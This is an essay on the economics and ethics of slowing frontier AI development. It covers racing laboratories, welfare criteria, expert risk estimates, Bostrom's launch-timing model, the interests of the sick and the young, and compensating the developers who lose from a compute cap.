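However, the two laboratories' estimates of their chances of winning add up to 160 per cent. If the first laboratory's actual chance is p, racing is worth 100p to it and 100(1 − p) to the second. The first does better by racing only if p is above 0.6, and the second only if p is below 0.4, so racing can't be better for both. If the odds are even, racing is worth 50 to each laboratory, compared with 60 for not racing.

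In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that this kind of agreement carries no moral weight. In his main example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some dislike their traditional way of life and expect the bridge to end it. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. An organisation that wants to fund the bridge can't appeal to what the people want, because their reasons contradict each other. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives an example closer to the AI race, in which two sides agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

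Mongin shows that if two rational people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference in the probabilities they assign is enough to construct a case of spurious unanimity. The laboratories fit his formal example exactly, since each prefers to win and thinks it is more likely to win.

He doesn't think spurious agreement on one option gives anyone a reason to choose the other. A legislator can dismiss the laboratories' shared preference for racing, but still needs an argument for restraint.

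Agreement in favor of a law deserves the same scrutiny. A leading laboratory might support a waiting period because it expects to keep its lead, while a follower supports it because it expects to catch up. If those were their only reasons, their joint support would be as spurious as the laboratories' joint preference for racing. Their agreement would mean more if both also expected the delay to make AI safer, and each found it worthwhile for that reason alone.

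### Two repairs to the Pareto test

Gilboa and colleagues propose to keep the Pareto test but add a condition. A change is a no-betting Pareto improvement if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and there is also a single set of probabilities under which they would all still prefer it. People may disagree as long as the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. For example, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90 per cent chance of success but can't bear the risk, and Barry, an investor, puts the chance at 30 per cent. A deal in which Barry funds it for half the profit passes the test, because both would also want the deal if they both believed Agnes's figure.

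This test ranks neither the race nor restraint above the other. Moving from restraint to the race fails because no shared probability makes racing better for both laboratories, and the reverse move fails because both laboratories prefer the race by their own beliefs. The race therefore can't be defended as an improvement for everyone, but the test can never justify a law to a developer that objects, because a change passes only if everyone affected already wants it.

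The added condition is also fairly easy to satisfy, because the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose a defender of the race adds a third possibility, in which AI creates such abundance that both laboratories get 100 whoever wins. If both gave this a probability above 20 per cent and otherwise thought each equally likely to win, both would prefer to race. Racing would therefore pass the test even if neither laboratory believed the abundance was possible. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the result can depend on which possibilities the analyst includes. Gilboa and Samuelson later add, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, that the test may be too narrow for people who do not assign a single probability to each outcome, as is probably true of most people when they think about AI.

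Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, are more willing to overrule what people want. In their opening example, Joe is 90 per cent sure that a pillow contains natural down, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it doesn't. They bet $100 and cut the pillow open, and the winner pays $50 to replace it. Each expects to make $35, but an observer can see that together they will lose $50, whatever is in the pillow.

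Their belief-neutral criterion generalises this. One option is better than another if its total is higher under every reasonable belief. The reasonable beliefs are those of the people involved and every weighted average of them. In the laboratories' case, p can be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. At every value in that range, the race is worth 100 in total and restraint is worth 120, so restraint is better.

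That result depends on giving the two laboratories equal weight. Brunnermeier and colleagues also have a version without fixed weights. In it, an option is inefficient if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make someone better off and no one worse off. If p is 0.8, the first laboratory expects 80 from racing, so it would accept restraint only if the second paid it at least 20. If p is 0.2, the first has to pay the second. Officials could therefore know that the race is wasteful without knowing which laboratory should pay the other.

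The criterion gives no answer when people disagree about which option has the higher total. Suppose the developer in the opening example has a rival just like it. A safe victory by either is worth 1.3 to the two of them together, and so is safe restraint. Restraint is safer, so it has the higher total on both sets of estimates. But if delay makes a safe outcome worth 5 per cent less, restraint leads by 1.11 to 0.62 on the alarmed estimates and trails by 1.21 to 1.22 on the sceptical ones, so the criterion ranks neither option above the other.

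In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise planners not to intervene in the market. This is a sensible default for a bet between two economists, but when a danger falls on everyone, not intervening settles the dispute in the sceptic's favor.

Brunnermeier and colleagues also assume that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted. When two rivals each claim an 80 per cent chance of winning, at least one is overconfident. But when one expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another at 50 per cent, both may have reasoned carefully from different starting points. Brunnermeier and colleagues mostly set aside this second kind of disagreement, though it may be the usual kind in disputes about AI.

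### What experts currently estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10 per cent of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 5 per cent if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 per cent. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore come from different expectations of how capable AI will become.

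Members of the public were less worried than experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62 per cent. A legislature that relied on public estimates might therefore regulate less than one that relied on experts.

Individual experts differ far more than these medians suggest. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over humanity's future. The median answer was 5 per cent, the mean was 16.2 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, from under 0.01 per cent for the computer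 scientist Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that the numbers are not strictly comparable because people mean different things by "doom".

Kauk asked 241 AI models the same question, and their median answer was 10 per cent, with little spread. The models probably learned their answers from published human estimates, so the result doesn't settle the matter.

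Critics question whether the researcher survey measured a real opinion. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. The organisers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about similar outcomes in four different ways, and that the median answer was 5 per cent for three of the questions and 10 per cent for the fourth. These results show that the exact wording mattered little, but they don't fully answer Dietterich, since all four questions concerned outcomes like extinction.

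Unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts may explain some of the low estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21 per cent of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts knew the fewest such concepts. However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so the knowledge may not cause the worry.

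Other sceptics know these arguments well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence. Someone who holds this view could accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that slowing research is the best response.

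### Whose estimates a law should use

Relying on a developer's own risk estimates would give it a veto over the law, even though those estimates seem the natural choice for justifying the law to that developer. A developer that sincerely put the risk near zero would be exempt, while Anthropic, whose chief executive has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, would have to slow down. Every developer would have a reason to avoid looking for danger, or to deny finding it.

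The developer's own risk estimates still matter as a check on its complaints. Brunnermeier and colleagues suggest judging harm to others by the beliefs of whoever causes it. By that standard, the sceptical developer in the opening example has a weak complaint, because by its own estimates racing adds four percentage points to everyone's risk of extinction. The standard does not restrain a developer that sees no risk.

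Gilboa and colleagues give another reason not to let the developer's beliefs decide. They can imagine someone arguing that adults should be free to bet their own money on odd beliefs, but not that a pension fund should be free to bet its members' savings that way. A frontier developer is more like the pension fund because it risks other people's lives on its estimate, and most of those people, unlike the fund's members, never chose it to act for them.

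The regulator's estimate has a practical advantage because somebody has to make the decision. But policy professionals hold biased beliefs too, according to experimental evidence cited in *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025). A regulator may be too cautious because voters would blame it for a disaster but never notice a delayed cure, or too lenient because its government wants the industry's tax revenue. The regulator's estimate gives a developer no reason to accept the law unless the regulator can also show the grounds for it.

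An expert average seems more neutral, and some evidence supports it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that, on the 38 questions resolved so far, the group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's. But accuracy on those questions was almost uncorrelated with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025.

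A legislature would also have to choose which average to use. The mean in the researcher survey is more than three times the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A more fundamental difficulty is that some planners would reject averaging altogether. Mudekereza proves that, under one version of the Pareto principle, a planner who adds up everyone's welfare and worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted will always adopt one individual's beliefs and never blend them. Such a planner sees the blend as a statistical artifact, because if one expert puts the risk at zero and another at 20 per cent, nobody has given a reason to believe it is 10 per cent.

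Mongin shows that an average can also be badly wrong when people have private information. Suppose 1 per cent of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. Each then estimates the chance that they have drawn an even number of white balls between them. Both have drawn a white ball, but each thinks the other probably drew a black one, so each says 1 per cent. The average is also 1 per cent, but they have drawn two white balls, so the number is certainly even. Anyone who knew the setup could work this out from the two answers.

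Developers also have private information, such as test results and near misses. If each has seen one alarming incident and assumes it was a fluke, the average of their estimates will be too low. In Mongin's example, the problem disappears once the two people share their answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. Before collecting anyone's estimates, regulators should therefore make developers disclose incidents.

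A better standard is to consider every estimate of the risk that a reasonable person could hold on the public evidence. The law could then take account of a developer's private belief that its models are safe if the developer published the tests behind it. But reasonable estimates will vary, and a legislature has to decide how many of them must support a rule. Requiring only one would let the most worried expert justify almost any rule, while requiring all of them would let the least worried expert block it.

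How much of the range supports a rule depends heavily on the losses the rule causes. Suppose a rule halves the risk of catastrophe, r, but delay reduces the value of a safe future by a share d. If a catastrophe would destroy all of that value, someone with no stake in who wins should favor the rule when (1 − r/2)(1 − d) > 1 − r, which simplifies to r > 2d/(1 + d). This threshold is about 2 per cent when d is 1 per cent and about 18 per cent when d is 10 per cent.

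The cheaper rule is therefore worth its cost at the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent and at the 10 per cent that forecasters expect if progress is rapid, and it roughly breaks even at their 2 per cent for slow progress. The more expensive rule isn't worth its cost at any of these estimates, or even at the researchers' mean of 16.2 per cent. These comparisons are rough, because what the forecasters count as a catastrophe could leave most people alive. They still suggest that a legislature can defend a short waiting period without settling the argument about risk, but not a long pause.

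Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others guard against disasters that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is a good reason to take small probabilities seriously. However, nuclear safeguards let the plants keep running, whereas a halt of several decades would give up most of what advanced AI could do in that time. If the halt removed the entire risk, it would be worthwhile whenever r was greater than d. At a risk of 10 per cent, it would be worthwhile if it gave up less than a tenth of the value of a safe future.

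### Self-serving estimates and sincere doubt

Developers have a financial reason to believe that AI is safe, but some of their leaders give risk estimates well above the researchers' median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Elon Musk of xAI, for example, at 10 to 30 per cent. Self-interest may distort how developers compare themselves with rivals more than how they judge the danger. As in Carlsmith's race, each may think itself the safer builder. A chief executive who believes this can sincerely call AI terrifying and still build it as fast as possible.

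Regulators can check these comparative beliefs more easily than beliefs about extinction. If three laboratories claim chances of winning that add up to 200 per cent, a regulator can discount the claims without knowing anything about AI. It can also roughly compare the laboratories' safety records.

People who favor limits can fool themselves too. Campaigners who have spent years warning of disaster would find it hard to admit they were wrong. They may also misjudge how widely others share their view, because they mostly meet people who agree with them. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. These biases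 are a reason to judge both campaigners and developers by evidence that others can check, though they don't show that either group is wrong.

Some sceptics have no such motive, or have made an honest effort to correct for it. The head of a laboratory might read the arguments, publish her company's test results, and still put the risk at 1 per cent. By her estimate, even the cheaper rule would do more harm than good. Officials owe her an answer to her evidence, and a rule that can change if she turns out to be right. A public hearing would not be enough if they listened and then passed the bill they had already written.

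Carlsmith suggests that people who dismiss the risk should ask what it would take to change their minds. Regulators who impose a rule on them should have to answer the same question. A statute could name the test results that would shorten a waiting period, and let the period expire unless the regulator renewed it and published its reasons. Sceptics would then have a reason to produce evidence that might settle the disagreement.

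A developer who disagrees with the public about the risk is not owed a veto over a compute limit or pause, because other people would bear most of the harm if she were wrong. But if she has carefully estimated that the rule isn't good for her, legislators can't honestly tell her that it is. They have to appeal to what she owes the people her work might endanger.

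## Who gains and who loses when advanced AI is delayed

Slowing a developer's work does not benefit everyone whom that work might endanger. A healthy 20-year-old loses little by waiting for AI that is less likely to kill her. A man with advanced heart disease may die waiting for a treatment that the same AI would have made possible. To justify a delay to both of them, a legislator needs to know how much each stands to gain or lose.

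In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, best known for his work on the risk of human extinction, argues largely against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, so he does not regard a world without superintelligence as a safe alternative. He counts only the interests of people already alive and leaves future generations for later work.

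### Launching now, later or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average person has 40 years left without it. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens expected life when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97 per cent.

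That threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. The threshold also applies only if the alternative is never launching. That would be the choice under a permanent ban, but a compute cap or waiting period only postpones the launch, and safety research may reduce the danger in the meantime.

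In his next model, Bostrom therefore looks for the best date. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and λ the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that the risk after t years is p₀e^(−λt). A person's expected remaining life is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−λt))/m₁.

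The first term is the number of years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance of a safe launch and by 1,400 years. The total is highest if people launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ).

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people would launch once the chance of killing everyone fell to 18.6 per cent, because waiting another year would then lose more expected life to ordinary deaths than the extra research would save. Reaching that level would take 8 months from a starting risk of 20 per cent and 9.4 years from 50 per cent. If safety work halved the risk every year, they would wait 2.6 years from a starting risk of 20 per cent and launch at 3.4 per cent. If it removed only 1 per cent of the risk each year, they would launch at once at any risk below 69 per cent, because waiting would gain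 them so little.

Bostrom then adds other things people care about. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| What the model counts | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Years of life, discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
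| Discounting, with life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Discounting, better life and risk aversion | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future favors a longer delay because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries of life that a launch might add, but barely reduces the importance of the risk of dying soon. If life after launch would be much better than life now, discounting favors a shorter delay instead, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

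Risk aversion also lengthens the delay, though Bostrom assumes only mild risk aversion. He values a life of L years in proportion to L^(1−γ), with a γ of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. Someone with that γ would accept an even chance of dying today for about 2.5 times their remaining life. A more cautious person might want 32 times, which corresponds to a γ of 0.8. For that person, the highest risk of death at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97 per cent to about 51 per cent.

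The death rate matters even more. Bostrom's model uses an annual rate of 2.5 per cent, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's people. Carlsmith also thinks 2.5 per cent is too high. At a starting risk of 20 per cent, using 0.75 per cent in the formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to more than 11 years. The lower rate is closer for the short delays that legislators are considering, because 2.5 per cent greatly overstates how many people will die in the next few years. It is too low for long delays, since a constant 0.75 per cent would mean the average person had 133 years left to live.

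Bostrom also argues that a pause does more good late than early, and sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, researchers can test the system itself instead of guessing from weaker ones. He assumes that safety then improves very fast for about four months, quickly for another year, and slowly after that. If such a system existed today and carried a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years.

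If Bostrom is right that safety research would advance rapidly once developers had a finished system to study, a waiting period near the end of development would add more safety for each month that patients lose than a compute cap that slows the whole approach. But that rapid progress is a guess, and it depends on developers keeping control of the system while they study it. Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could backfire, and he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

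### Why the old and sick have less time to wait

People differ in how likely they are to survive a delay. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want advanced AI to arrive earlier than people who are comfortable should. People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose by gambling on better ones. People in poor countries are younger on average than people in rich countries, but still have fewer years left to live.

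We can work out the size of the conflict under one strong assumption, that almost all of what matters to a person is surviving to a safe launch, because life afterwards would be so long. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if AI is launched today and r if it is launched in a year, and that a person has a chance m of dying during that year. Launching now gives this person a 0.8 chance of reaching the life that follows. Waiting a year gives them a chance of (1 − m)(1 − r), so waiting is better for them only if this is greater than 0.8.

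For someone with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year, the risk must therefore fall by about 8.9 percentage points. It must fall by 0.6 points for someone at the world average of 0.75 per cent, and by 0.06 points for a healthy 20-year-old. The same calculation for other starting risks gives the following.

| Risk of catastrophe today | Fall needed in a year: seriously ill person (m = 10%) | World average (m = 0.75%) | Healthy 20-year-old (m = 0.07%) |
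|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 points | 0.38 points | 0.04 points |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 0.60 points | 0.06 points |
| 5% | No fall is enough | 0.72 points | 0.07 points |
| 1% | No fall is enough | 0.75 points | 0.07 points |

If a year's safety work cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the 20-year-old's chance of reaching a safe launch would rise from 80 to 81.9 per cent, and the average person's to 81.4 per cent. The sick person's would fall to 73.8 per cent. The delay would lower the chance for anyone whose yearly risk of dying is above about 2.4 per cent, which is roughly the rate for Americans in their early seventies.

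Shorter delays also have to reduce risk more to be worthwhile for the seriously ill than for the average person. Gould and Bostock expect a 60-day waiting period to cause a 126-day delay. If the risk is 20 per cent, that delay would have to reduce it by 0.2 percentage points to be worthwhile for the average person, and by 3 points for a seriously ill person.

These figures assume that treatment arrives as soon as AI does. New medicines need trials, factories and clinics. If these took five years after any launch, the sick person would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving until treatment. The break-even point would not change, because the five years would follow any launch, early or late, but the loss from a year's delay would shrink from 6.2 points to 3.7. Someone with three months to live gains nothing from a launch today if the first treatments are five years off. This patient should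 prefer a delay, because an early launch only adds a chance of dying sooner. The people who lose most from delay are those who would live just long enough for treatment if AI came now.

Access matters in the same way for the poor. Bostrom does not address how the benefits of AI would be shared, although he notes that the country that leads its development might gain more than others. If a clinic in Malawi would get the new medicines twenty years after an American hospital, a farmer who depends on that clinic has much less reason to want advanced AI early than Bostrom's argument suggests.

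Bostrom thinks a planner who gives extra weight to the worst-off would choose an earlier launch than one who weighs everyone equally. That depends on who counts as worst off. If it is the people with the fewest years left, the old get more weight. If about seventy years make a full life and later years add little, the young have more at stake, and the best launch date moves later. Bostrom rejects this second view because he thinks late years seem less valuable only while old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

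Bostrom thinks old and young people's concerns for each other roughly cancel out when it comes to timing the launch of advanced AI. An old woman may want a later launch for her grandson's sake, but he may want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom is more worried about who would control a pause. If the people in charge are always healthy, each new group may prefer to wait a few more decades, and the launch might never come.

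### The case for people alive today

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argues that campaigners for a pause give the living too little weight. If each of the countless people who might exist in the future counts as much as anyone now alive, the eight billion people living today hardly affect the total. Barnett thinks a moral theory with that result is not worth taking seriously. He argues that delaying medical progress by law would gravely harm real people, much as a gunman harms a patient by stopping a surgeon from operating.

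He accepts that his case depends on the risk being fairly low. Someone who put the chance of extinction above 50 per cent would have good reason to want a delay, but he thinks that if the chance is below about 15 per cent, people alive today would do better to speed up AI development.

The break-even figures partly support him. If the risk is 1 per cent, a year's delay would have to remove three-quarters of it to benefit the average person. At 5 per cent, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, it would have to remove about a seventh. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, delay helps the average person only when the risk is above about 7 per cent. A campaigner who accepts the researchers' median therefore can't assume that another year's delay would benefit most people now alive.

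Barnett's comparison with the surgeon overlooks that an operation normally endangers only the patient, whereas launching superintelligence would endanger eight billion people at once, most of them less sick than the patient. The calculation also favors delay if safety research moves faster. If research halved the risk each year, waiting a year would help the average person at any starting risk above about 1.5 per cent.

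### Higher incomes buy less risk than longer lives

Much of the benefit people expect from AI is wealth. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, studies how long a society should run a technology that makes it richer but might wipe it out. Suppose each year of running AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Another year is then worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten years' consumption. If they value it at six at first, they should run AI. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so that value eventually rises above ten and they should stop.

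How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, they should stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, when their incomes have risen by 57 per cent and they have run a total risk of 4.4 per cent.

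Unlike material gains from AI, longer life does not lose its value as people get richer. Jones finds that society can tolerate a much larger risk of extinction if AI also lowers death rates. Most of the case for accepting a high risk therefore depends on medical advances. Someone who expects AI to bring cheaper goods and better software, but not longer lives, has little reason to accept such a risk.

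Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) extends the model to pauses. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results include some cases where a pause is worthwhile.

Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value American policymakers put on a life, about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, this valuation justifies spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. An earlier draft compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

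That is a strong argument for sacrificing a lot for safety, but it does not show that delay is the best way to do so. Delay does the most harm to people who are ill, whereas taxes take the most from people with high incomes.

### Counting the people who come later

Carlsmith considers the same trade-off for civilisation as a whole. Just as a person may die of something else before superintelligence can be launched safely, humanity may destroy itself in some other way, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He puts that risk at about 0.1 per cent a year, or 10 per cent over a century. Even if superintelligence would eliminate it, another year's delay helps civilisation survive as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. For a year's delay to benefit people now alive, the minimum reduction needed is somewhere under one percentage point. Carlsmith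 thinks either reduction is easy to achieve each year for at least a few years.

The gap between the two figures matters most for long delays. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, waiting improves civilisation's chances for about 29 years, but a seriously ill person loses from the first year.

Even a modest concern for later generations changes Bostrom's results. A reader who commented on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran its model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come after them. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live 1,008 years, instead of 1,120.

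Carlsmith does not think this supports every pause. The estimate of yearly danger from other causes is a rough guess, and the danger may be rising as AI makes biological weapons easier to build. He criticises campaigners who would halt AI over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast the risk is falling, or who would resume development only with something close to proof of safety. If research has stopped making AI much safer, further waiting exposes civilisation to other dangers for little benefit.

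Barnett's objection is more radical. He argues that if AI replaced humanity, civilization might go on, with AIs living lives as valuable as ours. In his view, human extinction would be a disaster for the people it killed but would not destroy the value of the whole future, and he suspects that people who disagree are favoring their own species. His argument depends on the AIs being conscious and their lives being good. He grants that nobody knows whether they would be, but that uncertainty is a poor reason to risk the lives of eight billion people who are certainly conscious.

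Justifying a policy to each person also treats future people differently from adding up everyone's gains and losses. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born never exist, so they cannot receive a justification or complain that they lack one. Living people can object to the loss of future generations, however, because many of them want their children to have children.

### What people want besides longer lives

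Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's model covers only people who exist today and measures their well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, and would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should want advanced AI sooner than most people do, but he worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

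Häggström also objects that Bostrom does not mention consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched superintelligence.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection in a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He writes that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Other commenters add that many people, religious or not, do not want to live for centuries. These people would gain little from the model's main benefit but would still face the risk.

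In his replies, Bostrom says he sees the view he is exploring as one part of a fuller morality, worth examining separately, and does not hold it to be correct. He also suggests that AI could help people understand the world better. These replies are a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy. But a legislator who told people that developing AI quickly was in their interests would need to know what those people want, and Bostrom accepts that their preferences may not match the interests he models.

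Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt the model. If it described people's interests correctly, most people ought to be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives. They aren't, and it is not clear that they are mistaken.

Another problem arises because the risk in Bostrom's simplest model could, as he notes, also stand for the share of people who die. A gamble with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years is then as good as a deal that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and lets the rest live that long. Both offer an average of 42 years, two more than people have now. Most people would find the deal monstrous. Yet it is better for future generations than the gamble, because it is certain to leave survivors who could have children. Anyone who finds the deal monstrous and cares even slightly about future generations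 should therefore think the gamble is worse.

A defender of the model can reply that killing people by lottery is different from letting a risky technology go ahead, and that the deal leaves people with terribly unequal lives. Those differences may explain part of the horror, but not why it would be better for everyone to die together. The comparison also holds at lower risks. Launching at a risk of 18.6 per cent, the level Bostrom's formula gives when the risk falls by a tenth each year, has the same expected death toll as killing 1.5 billion people. This shows that a longer average life is not enough to justify a risk to each person who bears it. It does not prove that launching would be wrong, since people also die during a delay.

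### Whether a delay could leave nobody worse off

A delay could leave most people better off and still fail the Pareto test, which requires that no one be made worse off. It is almost certain to fail if judged ex post, by what finally happens to people. About 7 in 10,000 healthy 20-year-olds die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, and a safe launch a year earlier might have saved some of them. But healthy 20-year-olds all gain from the delay ex ante, in their prospects before anyone knows the outcome, if it reduces the risk from AI by even a tenth of a percentage point.

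The seriously ill are the harder case, because many of them lose by either standard. When someone's chance of dying during a delay is higher than the risk of catastrophe from launching today, the delay lowers their chance of reaching a safe launch even if it removes that risk entirely. Some of these people will be too sick to benefit from an early launch, and others will care more about their grandchildren than about themselves. But among the tens of millions who die each year, some would surely have lived long enough for treatment and want it.

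The delay might harm nobody if medicine improved enough while people waited. Carlsmith points out that AI well short of superintelligence could lower death rates during a slowdown, and Bostrom agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would make much longer delays worthwhile. The form of the rule affects how much AI could help medicine during the delay. SB 27 would let hospitals and drug companies use each new model immediately, while the treaty draft would stop developers from training any model above its compute limit.

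Medical treatment would have to improve greatly during a delay to leave seriously ill patients no worse off. If a year's delay cut the risk from AI from 20 to 18 per cent, a patient with a 10 per cent chance of dying in that year would break even only if better treatment brought that chance down to 2.4 per cent. No legislature can promise that to every patient. A delay can still be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement, but it makes some of these patients worse off unless they get something else in return.

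## Whether compensation can make the rule acceptable to those who lose

Money is the obvious compensation for people who lose by a law. If the winners gain more than the losers lose, they can compensate the losers in full and still be better off. Doing so turns a Kaldor-Hicks improvement into a Pareto improvement.

Suppose a compute cap costs laboratory A 60 and laboratory B 20. Laboratory C gains 10 because its rivals slow down, and the public gains 100.

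| Party | Cap alone | Payment | Cap with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | −60 | +60 | 0 |
| Laboratory B | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| Laboratory C | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Public | +100 | −80 | +20 |
| Total | +30 | 0 | +30 |

The public can pay the whole 80 and keep 20. C can contribute at most 10 without becoming a loser itself, so the public has to pay at least 70. However they divide the bill, a surplus of 30 remains. The Pareto test does not settle who should get this surplus, so the parties can still disagree over it.

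The public's gain of 100 is a net figure and may include losses. People whom the cap makes safer might gain 130, while patients who have to wait longer for a treatment lose 30. The patients then need compensation too, which brings the bill to 110 out of gains of 140. The money also has to come from the people who gain, because a tax on everyone would make the patients pay part of their own compensation.

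All of these figures use today's race as the baseline, so A's 60 counts as a loss even if A had no right to the profits. Someone who thinks A had no such right may want A to pay the people it endangers instead of receiving compensation.

### Cash, permits and shares in later profits

A government could tax the winners and pay A and B in cash. Taxes discourage work and investment and take officials to collect, so compensation costs more than the amount A and B receive. If each unit of compensation costs taxpayers 1.3 units, paying them 80 costs 104, and the public ends up 4 worse off unless C pays part of the bill. If each unit costs more than 1.375, even the combined gains of 110 are too small to cover the compensation.

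Cash compensation also gives companies a reason to try to qualify for it. A developer that expects payment for idle research chips might buy more of them before the law takes effect. Basing payments on the compute each company had before the bill was introduced would limit this.

Under a permit system, the government would fix the total amount of research compute and issue permits that developers could trade. Suppose developers A and B hold 50 permits each, and the research each permit allows is worth 3 to A and 1 to B. If B sells A ten permits at a price of 2 each, both developers gain 10, and total compute stays the same.

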